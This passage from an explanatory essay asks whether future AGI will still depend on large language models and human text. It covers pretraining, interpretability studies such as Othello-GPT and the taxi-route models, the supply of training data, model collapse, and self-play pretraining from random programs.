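# Whether future AGI will still depend on large language models and human data

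## What a later AI system could take over from language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and the companies behind them hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

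Researchers disagree about whether an LLM can become an AGI. If it can't, and the first AGI has a quite different design, that system might still start from an LLM's trained network, learn from text that LLMs wrote, or exist only because LLMs did the research behind it. Or it might use no language model at all and still learn most of what it knows from the human writing that LLMs are trained on. A system could depend on language model technology without depending on human data, or the reverse.

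### How a language model works

Most current LLMs are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their scores. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Because attention compares each token with all those before it, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. Most rival designs are meant to avoid this growth in computation.

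The knowledge sits in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion. They start out random. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, the network reads real text and guesses each next token, and a formula called the cross-entropy loss scores the guesses:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives "Paris" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and this continues for trillions of tokens. Learning grammar and learning facts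 both lower the penalty.

The formula is not specific to language or people. The tokens could stand for chess moves, pixels or the output of a program. The formula also does not favour truth. A model reaches the lowest possible loss when its probabilities match those of the data, including common mistakes, so what it learns comes from the data it has to predict.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Further training makes it more reliable at both. In one kind, people rate the model's answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error, makes the preferred behaviour more likely. In another, the model earns a reward for correctly solving coding or mathematics problems that a program can check. The second kind accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, according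 to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. The same article says that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining on human material.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop up to and beyond human level, reports that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the compute they use (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). A lab can spend most of its compute on tasks that a program generates and checks, and still rely on human text for most of its model's knowledge of the world.

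Developers freeze a language model's weights when training ends. Every user gets the same weights, and conversations don't change them. The model holds what a user tells it in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Products work around this limit with stored notes and search.

### What counts as AGI

In the most usable definition, from Genewein and colleagues, an AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They note that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. By this definition, a model that proves theorems but can't learn a new job over several months would not count as an AGI.

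*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight other definitions, from doing most economically valuable work to automating nearly all AI research. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The choice of definition matters because, if it is loose enough to include Astra, the first AGI is an LLM and the question of what AGI will descend from is already settled.

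Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a much harder test, the "Einstein test", which 程 (2026) describes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. The test gives a system all of human scientific knowledge from before 1901 and checks whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 papers unprompted. Because the system starts with that knowledge, it could pass and still depend completely on human data.

### Five kinds of inheritance

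A successor could take over five different things from LLMs and from the way people build them.

| What passes on | An example | Does human data come with it? |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture, or layout of the computations | Transformer layers with random starting weights, in a network that learns to steer a robot | No |
| The method of predicting data at scale | A network that learns to predict the next frame of a video | Only where people made the data |
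| The trained weights | A network that starts from an LLM's weights and then learns a new skill | Yes, as whatever the LLM learned from it |
| The data | Books and ratings from people, or exercises that an LLM wrote | Yes from people, and at second hand from an LLM |
| Research labour | An LLM that works out a better learning algorithm | Not necessarily |

Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss AI systems that improve their successors. They call better code and designs "genetic" improvement, and passing on data, such as proofs, software tools or a model's own written reasoning, "memetic" improvement. A system's design determines how capable it could become with ideal data and compute, and how efficiently it gets there, while its data determine what it can actually do. Design and data can vary independently. For example, AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught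 itself chess and Go, became superhuman by training each version on games the previous one had played, while its basic design stayed the same.

Unlike the other contributions, research labour may leave nothing behind in the finished system. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". If a later LLM invented a new algorithm that learned everything it knew inside a simulator, the resulting system would contain no transformer layers, inherited weights or text. But without the LLM, it would have arrived later or not at all.

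"Depends on" can also mean two things. A later system strictly depends on something if nobody could build the system without it using realistic resources. It practically depends on something if building the system without it would take far more compute, data or time. Even practical dependence may well decide what the first AGI looks like, since a lab that does without the thing has to compete with labs that use it.

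Practical dependence can also lessen over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a system could learn without human text but would need a thousand times the compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, that is a tenfold gain each year, so the extra compute would delay the system by about three years. If the algorithmic gains don't carry over to the new approach, the yearly gain is 3.75-fold and the delay is a little over five years. Both figures assume that the growth continues, which it may not. If the system needed 10²⁰ times the compute, no realistic budget would cover it, and the dependence would be strict.

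A later system could keep the human data and drop the architecture. For example, researchers could train a Mamba network from random starting weights on the same text as an existing LLM, with the same loss. Mamba processes text without standard attention, and its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. The new network would use neither the transformer's architecture nor its weights, but it would depend just as much on the people who wrote the text.

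It is also still a language model, because that term describes what a network learned to predict, not how its layers work. "AGI won't be a transformer" is therefore a much weaker claim than "AGI won't be a language model", and neither implies that AGI could do without human writing. People who argue about the future of LLMs often confuse these claims.

### Evolutions, paradigm shifts and common ancestors

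Genewein and colleagues describe the present recipe as pretraining large transformers on human data, fine-tuning them in several stages, then freezing the weights and adding computation and tools when the model is used. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, and they sort the possible remedies into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions would add much longer context, working memory, better decision-making by agents, and continual learning (learning during use without erasing what came before). They think some of these additions will be necessary. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, brain-like hardware, or pretraining by RL instead of prediction. They expect these shifts mainly if the evolutions stop producing improvements.

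An older poll is consistent with the consensus that Genewein and colleagues describe. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, TechSpot reported. The survey is old for this field, and the question was about making existing systems bigger, not about improving them. Some people disagree with the consensus, including Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, who holds the view in the title of Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Genewein and colleagues also see some theoretical support for the idea that the present approach could go a long way. A network that learns to predict enough varied data roughly approximates an ideal universal predictor, and in theory, combining such a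 predictor with planning makes a general agent. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

The line between evolutions and paradigm shifts is blurry. World models, which predict how an environment will change, appear on both lists, and Mamba counts as an evolution although it replaces the transformer's central operation. More importantly, calling a system a paradigm shift doesn't tell us what it would inherit from language models. A network on brain-like hardware could train on the whole internet, while a system that learned by RL from the start might use no human text.

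In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander arranges the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, which he uses to forecast when a new paradigm might arrive. The stages are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. He then asks which "common ancestor" AGI and LLMs will share. Both will very likely descend from neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably from deep learning as well. Well-known sceptics mostly think the field went wrong with the transformer and the LLM, so even they accept that AGI could share much of the earlier work.

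The tree is limited here because it tracks inventions, not data. Two designs that diverged in 2010 can still train on the same data, and one can train on text the other generated. Evolutionary trees of bacteria have a similar limitation, because bacteria swap genes across distant branches. A later AI system could therefore depend heavily on language models even if their common ancestor is remote.

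Opinion falls into roughly four positions. The first is that LLMs will scale to AGI, helped by their own contributions to research. Sarma and colleagues give Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the leading example of this view. The second is that LLMs will become one component of a larger system. *Position* (2026) argues for systems of agents over a single scaled-up model, and the start-up Unreasonable Labs combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning. The third is that LLMs will become good enough at research to invent their own replacement. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, described that possibility to the publication Transformer, though he doubts it will happen soon. The fourth is that AGI will come by a separate path. Those who expect this include Yann LeCun, who favors world models, David Silver and Richard Sutton, who favor learning from experience, and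 Steven Byrnes, who expects a more brain-like learning algorithm.

Hassabis, who was chief executive of Google DeepMind until he became its chair, mostly sides with those who see LLMs as a component of AGI. In April 2026, while he was still chief executive, an interviewer asked him how much of AGI's final architecture already exists, and named pretraining, RL from human feedback and step-by-step reasoning. He said he was "pretty sure" all three would be part of it (Y Combinator, *Demis Hassabis*), but that continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and consistency remain unsolved. He agreed that the field is using "duct tape" for memory, because developers put everything into the context window, and a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. He thought it was about 50-50 whether incremental improvements to existing techniques would be enough or one or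 two big ideas were still missing.

This is one person's bet, and Hassabis's company sells LLMs, although he has also seen far more unpublished work than most people who offer such numbers. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October he expected AGI within two to three years. His 50% is the chance that present methods need a big addition, not the chance that AGI leaves language models behind. In both of his scenarios, the present methods stay in the final system.

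## What a language model learns from human data without being taught it

Much of a language model's value to future AI systems comes from the grasp of everyday concepts it learns during pretraining, which nobody programs in. Pretraining only penalises bad guesses about the next token, so it isn't obvious why a network would learn more than statistics about which words follow which.

A good guess at the next word often depends on something the last few words don't contain. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a story that begins in a bar. "Three course menu" would be a plausible continuation based on the latest words alone, but a reader who remembers the bar will expect something else.

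To predict the next word in a story, a model may need to track what the characters believe as well as what has happened. Take this passage: "Maya puts the chocolate in the drawer and goes out. While she is away, Tom moves it to the cupboard. Maya comes home hungry and goes straight to the…" The next word should be "drawer". A model that tracks only the chocolate will favour "cupboard" and might give "drawer" a probability of 0.1. A model that also tracks what Maya has seen might give it 0.8. The penalty in bits is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct word, so it falls from about 3.32 to about 0.32, a reduction of 3 bits, or the information in three fair coin tosses.

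To see where the saving comes from, split the prediction into two parts:

p(word | text) = Σ p(word | situation) · p(situation | text)

Suppose that characters who think the chocolate is in the drawer go to the drawer 90% of the time, and characters who think it is in the cupboard go to the drawer 10% of the time. A model that assigns a 100% probability to Maya thinking it is in the cupboard gives "drawer" a probability of 0.1. A model that assigns an 87.5% probability to her still thinking it is in the drawer gives "drawer" a probability of 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. If the next word is "drawer", the second model's loss is three bits lower, entirely because it has a better estimate of Maya's belief.

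*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses the same split to prove a link between what a network learns from predicting tokens and the probabilities of the hidden concepts behind a text. The proof assumes plenty of data, a flexible enough network and successful training. It also assumes that earlier words affect the next one only through those concepts, which is false when a writer rhymes or repeats a phrase.

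People act on outdated information in novels, news reports, emails and court judgments. A network that can handle such cases in general saves bits on all of them, which adds up to far more than the three bits it would save on one word by memorising Maya's story.

Still, "forces" is a little too strong. Psychologists have used stories like Maya's to test children since the 1980s, and training data contains many of them. A model could do quite well just by learning that the answer is usually the first place mentioned. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what it does.

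### Beliefs inside the network

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama and Qwen models track characters' beliefs by reading and editing the models' activations, the numbers that pass through a network while it processes a text. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked the models what one character believes a container holds. They found that the models tag each character, container and drink as first or second, and store the tags of the matching character and container alongside each drink. When asked the question, the model uses these tags to find the right drink.

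Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying activations from the end of one story into a second. In one case, the right answer was tea for the first story and coffee for the second. When they copied activations from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the second story. The copied activations must have held a pointer to "the first drink", and the model looked up the word only afterwards. A model that had memorised typical answers wouldn't behave like this.

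In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested whether the mechanisms that language models use to track false beliefs are specific to minds. They compared false-belief stories with stories about outdated photographs, and with Python programs in which a copied list keeps its old value after the original changes. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads (parallel attention operations within each layer) signalled the mismatch between the outdated version and the current one in all three. When the researchers added the average signal from the photograph stories during belief stories, it shifted the model towards the other answer slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. Other transfers were weaker. On photograph stories, the signal from code had only 23% of the effect of the photographs' own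 signal.

The model apparently handles the Maya example partly by detecting that a record of any kind is out of date. People may do it differently, since most brain-imaging studies find a region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the model also has a mechanism just for beliefs. They also cite tests in which GPT-4o, now an old model, was only 9% accurate on stories chosen to be hard.

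### Othello

A board game is small enough for researchers to check what a model represents, whereas natural language describes too much for anyone to list everything a model ought to represent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Their small transformer, Othello-GPT, started from random weights and was trained only on lists of moves, such as E3 or D6. It was never given a board or the rules.

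One version was trained on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and retrained the network. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

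They then trained probes, small separate classifiers that try to predict the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. Because a network can contain information without using it, they also changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network continue. If the network used the board state encoded in its activations, its predictions should fit the edited position, and they did. The average number of wrong moves per position fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for positions that can't occur in real play.

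The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remaining doubt. The successful probes were small neural networks, so they may have computed the board from a record of the moves. Linear probes, which can only weigh and add activations, had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely settled this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe works, and simple vector arithmetic can edit the model's representation of the board.

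*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) set a stricter standard. It first calculated how much of the board a probe could get right by assuming that discs never change colour. The linear probe reached 99% accuracy, which closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

The result also holds for other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) lists several replications, including one in a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game. When trained on the full set of random games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates were roughly 3% to 6% when the models had to predict two moves in a row.

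Yuan and Søgaard also compared models pretrained on human text with copies trained from scratch. Pretraining often made the models perform worse, though Mistral was an exception. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 had an error rate of 74% with language pretraining and 49% without it.

Othello-GPT is relevant to the question of dependence mainly because a program can generate its training games. People invented the rules, but randomly played games contain no human strategy or explanation. Prediction can therefore recover hidden structure from any data shaped by that structure. Human text matters because of the particular structures that shaped it, some of which, unlike Othello, may be impossible to generate by computation alone.

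### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Good predictions don't prove that a network has a good internal model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and ends only when the board is full. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, but it would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

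For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues used New York taxi records and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers to predict the next turn of a route from its origin, its destination and the turns so far. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The first did very well on the obvious tests. For journeys that weren't in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

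Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks allowed the same onward routes to taxis that had reached the same intersection by different streets and had the same destination. A perfect map would score 1. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The map they drew from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a far more realistic map, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

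The problem appeared when the routes included detours. When random legal turns replaced 1% of the choices made by the network trained on shortest routes, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% of choices replaced, the share was 8%, and with 50% it was zero. The network trained on random walks did much better, with 97% valid routes at a detour rate of 50% and 74% at 75%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and came to a different conclusion, that the network had a good map but was losing track of the taxi's position on it. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, the network's next turn was right for the new location in 93% of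 test scenes, compared with 8% after random edits. The network loses track because it packs thousands of intersections into overlapping patterns of activity. On long, unusual journeys, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the success rate on their hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of those journeys still failed.

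The reanalysis doesn't change the verdict of Vafa and colleagues on the networks trained on shortest routes. In the main one, only 12.7% of intersections met the same 90% standard, and the network never completed the hardest detour test. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where the network trained on random games did well on their tests and the one trained on championship games did badly.

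In both cases, models learned less about the underlying world from purposeful behaviour than from aimless wandering. Quantity explains some of this, since there were 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes. But the set with altered street lengths had 31 million routes, and its network was about as bad as the one from the shortest routes, so variety seems to matter too. Human text is mostly purposeful, but it also includes plenty of mistakes, arguments and bad directions, which probably help models learn about the world.

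### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

If networks of different designs, trained on different data, end up with the same concepts, a successor to language models could learn those concepts itself instead of inheriting them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, for three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

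Certain learning methods place two items close together according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. With these methods, a network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would provably learn the same similarities if every event in the world produced exactly one picture and exactly one caption, because pictures and captions would then have identical patterns of co-occurrence. Colours come fairly close to this idealised case, and similarities between colour words, learned from text, roughly match the way people see colours.

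Their main measurement compares neighbours. Take 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, find the 10 others that a vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, find the 10 others that a language model represents most similarly. Then count how many of the 10 match, and average over all the pairs:

score = (1/n) · Σ |Nᵥ(i) ∩ Nₗ(i)| / k

Here n is the number of pairs, k is 10, and Nᵥ(i) and Nₗ(i) are the vision and language neighbours of pair i. The score would be 1 if the neighbours were identical and about 0.01 if they overlapped only by chance. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher when compared with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. They left open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

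Later tests have mostly made the hypothesis look weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend towards similar overall layouts largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours persisted.

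Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then tested whether nearest neighbours still matched in a much larger set. Among 1,024 items, two models may agree on the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car simply because there is only one other car. With 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of text models and pairs of image models still agreed well. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

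Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A larger collection makes the neighbour test stricter, which accounts for at least some of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction that Gröger and colleagues used can also remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match across many layers. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether overall layouts converge.

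Some of the similarity between language models may also come from their shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained transformers scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity and trained ones 0.612. This measure can rise with network size, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found signs in four models that convergence is real but depends on architecture.

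A later system that learned from enormous amounts of video would therefore probably separate dogs from cars and kitchens from streets, much as language models do. The evidence doesn't cover finer distinctions, or concepts that are hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The vision models in these studies learn largely from pictures that people chose to take and share, so their agreement with language models is weak evidence of what a system with no human data would learn.

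### Results without the process

A common objection to learning from text is that text records what people concluded but not how they got there. Transformer makes a version of this objection when it says that language models train on "the fruits of human learning". A textbook, for example, prints a theorem with its cleanest proof and omits the failed attempts that came before it.

Much human writing records the reasoning behind a result as well as the result. Students write out solutions line by line, judges explain why they rejected the losing side's argument, and programmers' forums are full of wrong guesses followed by error messages and corrections. To predict text like this, a model has to predict the next step of somebody's reasoning from the steps before it. A model can also learn a process from results alone. Othello-GPT was trained only on moves, yet it developed a way of working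 out the board. A process learned this way may not resemble the human one.

The taxi networks are some evidence for the objection, though. Networks trained on shortest routes, which contain no wrong turns, learned a poor map, and a polished journal article is more like a shortest route than a random walk. The objection is strongest where people edit out their mistakes before they publish, or never write the process down, as with most physical skills. Where a program can check the answers, RL can partly make up for the missing data by letting a model find steps that nobody recorded.

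### What "automatic understanding" means

The claim that language models understand human concepts automatically is defensible if it means that nobody labelled the concepts, wrote rules for them or chose which ones to teach. The concepts form during training because they lower the prediction error.

The learning still relied on human effort. Every novelist who kept track of which character knew what was producing training examples for Maya's story. The resulting understanding isn't necessarily reliable, as the taxi network with a good map showed, and a model that represents what people want won't necessarily act on it.

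Another limit concerns acquiring new representations after training. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines AI researcher Andrew Ng's argument that the Othello results show that language models build world models, and so understand the world to some degree. The experiments do show that the network, Othello-GPT, acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But it acquired that representation during training, and afterwards it could only use what it had, not acquire and keep a new one. A successor that started from a language model's weights would inherit all of the model's representations, but it would still need a way to make new ones.

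## How much of that learning could be produced by computation alone

Othello-GPT learned the board from games that a program can produce in any quantity. Human text is scarcer, and the companies that train language models may run short of it within a few years, so they have a practical reason to find out how much of pretraining could use computer-generated data instead. A later AI system would not need human data for anything it could learn from computation alone.

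### The supply of human text

The standard estimate of the supply of text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they updated in 2024. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages with around 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens, and their median was 510 trillion once they allowed for the uncertainty in each number. They thought only 10% to 40% of web text was good enough to train on, but a model can learn from the same text several times, which they treated as multiplying the supply by up to five. Epoch AI's own summary of the paper, under the same title, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

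In 2024, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives 10 × 2.4⁴, or about 330 trillion tokens, so they would match the stock of public text around 2028. The forecast's full range was 2026 to 2032. It left out private documents, images and video.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on that forecast. It also notes that several leading labs no longer publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't easily check how close the labs are to the limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data already somewhat reduces the gains from bigger pretraining runs, although RL has kept overall progress going. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck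 isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

A growing share of new web text also comes from language models. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. It found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on 10% of the pages, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. The detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages collected before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms can't explain much of the rise.

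Developers have responded partly by finding more human data. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying used books in orders of up to a million copies. Amazon has licensed articles from the New York Times, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Developers also get more out of the text they have by removing duplicates and filtering out bad pages. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested old and new model designs on old and new datasets at small scale, and credited most of the improvement since 2019 to the data.

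### Training on a model's own output

The other response is synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or a program. Developers already use a lot of it. Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* lists Trinity Large, an Arcee model trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its dataset drew on more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens of web-style text, code and other material. Datology AI, which curated the data, claims in *BeyondWeb* that models can train up to 7.7 times faster on its synthetic data than on open web data. The company sells data curation, so the figure is probably close to a best case.

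Most synthetic training data still depends on people, because the models that write it learned from human text. It can also be worse than human text. Gal and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that models trained indiscriminately on the output of earlier models develop permanent defects and lose rarer content. They called this "model collapse" and found it in both language models and much simpler statistical models.

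Rare content is lost first because a model's output can omit it by chance. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a particular village, and that a model learns this frequency exactly and then generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model trained only on the successor's output learns that the village exists. Something mentioned in one document in ten would almost certainly appear in the 1,000 documents.

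Later research summarised by Stanford HAI found that developers can avoid model collapse by keeping real data in the training set, though adding more synthetic data doesn't necessarily improve the model. Training on a mixture of real and synthetic data is sometimes five to ten times faster, but the finished models are no better than those trained on real data. Models trained only on synthetic data have done well mainly when they were small or built for a narrow task. Forethought also reports that purely synthetic data often does worse than mixtures that keep some human data.

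Computation can also add information that a model lacked by checking the model's output. If a program runs each piece of code that the model writes and discards the failures, the remaining code shows which attempts work. But to check whether the village is real, someone has to consult a record or go and look.

### Learning from random computation

Model collapse happens because each model learns from an imperfect copy of human text. A more radical approach is to train on data that has no connection to people. This seems like it shouldn't work, because a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that computing on a signal can't add information to it. A program fed random numbers therefore can't produce information about the world.

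Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replies that useful training data needs structure as well as information. A string of random characters contains as much information as a string can, but a model learns nothing from it, because no character helps to predict the next. Bloem borrows a variation on the monkey that eventually types the works of Shakespeare. A monkey at a computer would produce the plays faster than one at a typewriter, because it would only have to type a program that prints them, and the regularities in language allow that program to be shorter than the plays.

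Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights. The networks' output is still meaningless, but some characters and patterns recur in it, so a model can partly predict it. A transformer trained on such output then did better than chance at predicting each of six simple datasets it had never seen. On some, it also beat a Markov model, which counts what usually follows the last few characters. Larger transformers did better, and this pretraining made later training on real data faster.

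For example, a character that is common at the start of a text will probably be common at the end. That holds for English, Chinese, computer code and music, so a model can learn it from any of them, or from the output of random computation. But a model can't learn which characters are common in English from random computation. This difference between general patterns and those specific to one kind of data explains most of the results that follow.

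### Self-play from random weights

Most random programs are useless for training because they print nothing, repeat one number forever or produce noise. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a second network to look for useful ones. The method is related to AlphaZero, which generated its own games, but it doesn't use a game. Unlike Absolute Zero, a self-play method for language models that starts from a pretrained model, it starts both networks with random weights.

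One network, the generator, writes programs. The other, the learner, predicts what they print. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of new programs, to which the method adds some programs from earlier rounds and some altered copies of successful ones.
2. A simulated computer runs them all, and each prints a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255.
3. The learner predicts each next byte and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, just as a language model does with text.
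4. The generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like those that scored well.

The programming language is a version of Brainfuck, which has only eight instructions. They move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, repeat a block of instructions, and read or print a byte. For example, the program +[.++] adds one to a cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds two, giving 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With enough time and memory, programs in this language can perform any computation a computer can. Cowsik and colleagues also made sure that every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't produce a syntax error.

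Choosing the reward was the hard part. They first considered rewarding programs whose output was difficult to predict, but a program can make its output as difficult as it likes by printing random bytes. They settled on a reward that compares two directions. One is the direction in which a program's output would push the learner's weights. The other is the direction in which the weights have actually moved since the halfway point of training so far:

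r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

The gradient ∇L(y) describes how the learner's loss on output y would change with each weight. θ_past and θ_now are the earlier and current weights, and P adjusts for the step size training uses for each weight. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

For example, if we ignore P, a learner might have just two weights, which have moved by +2 and +1 since the halfway point. A program whose output would push them by +0.5 and +0.5 scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A program the learner has already mastered wouldn't push them at all, so it scores 0. One that would push them by −1 and +2 also scores −2 + 2 = 0, because that direction is unrelated to what the learner has been learning. Random noise should mostly produce pushes of this last kind. The highest-scoring programs are therefore new to the learner but build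 on what it has shown it can learn.

Tests on a small learner with one million weights suggest that the reward improves learning. Cowsik and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text in bits per byte, where guessing evenly among all 256 byte values scores 8. The loss was 5.34 with the reward, 5.96 when they shuffled the rewards among the programs in each batch, and 7.75 with random programs and no generator. When they reversed the reward, so that the generator searched for the worst programs, the loss rose to 10.62, worse than guessing.

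### How well it worked

They then trained larger learners and tested them on text, images, speech, music, DNA, computer code and formal mathematics. None of this material had ever changed the weights of either network. On each dataset, the loss fell along a power law as they spent more compute:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

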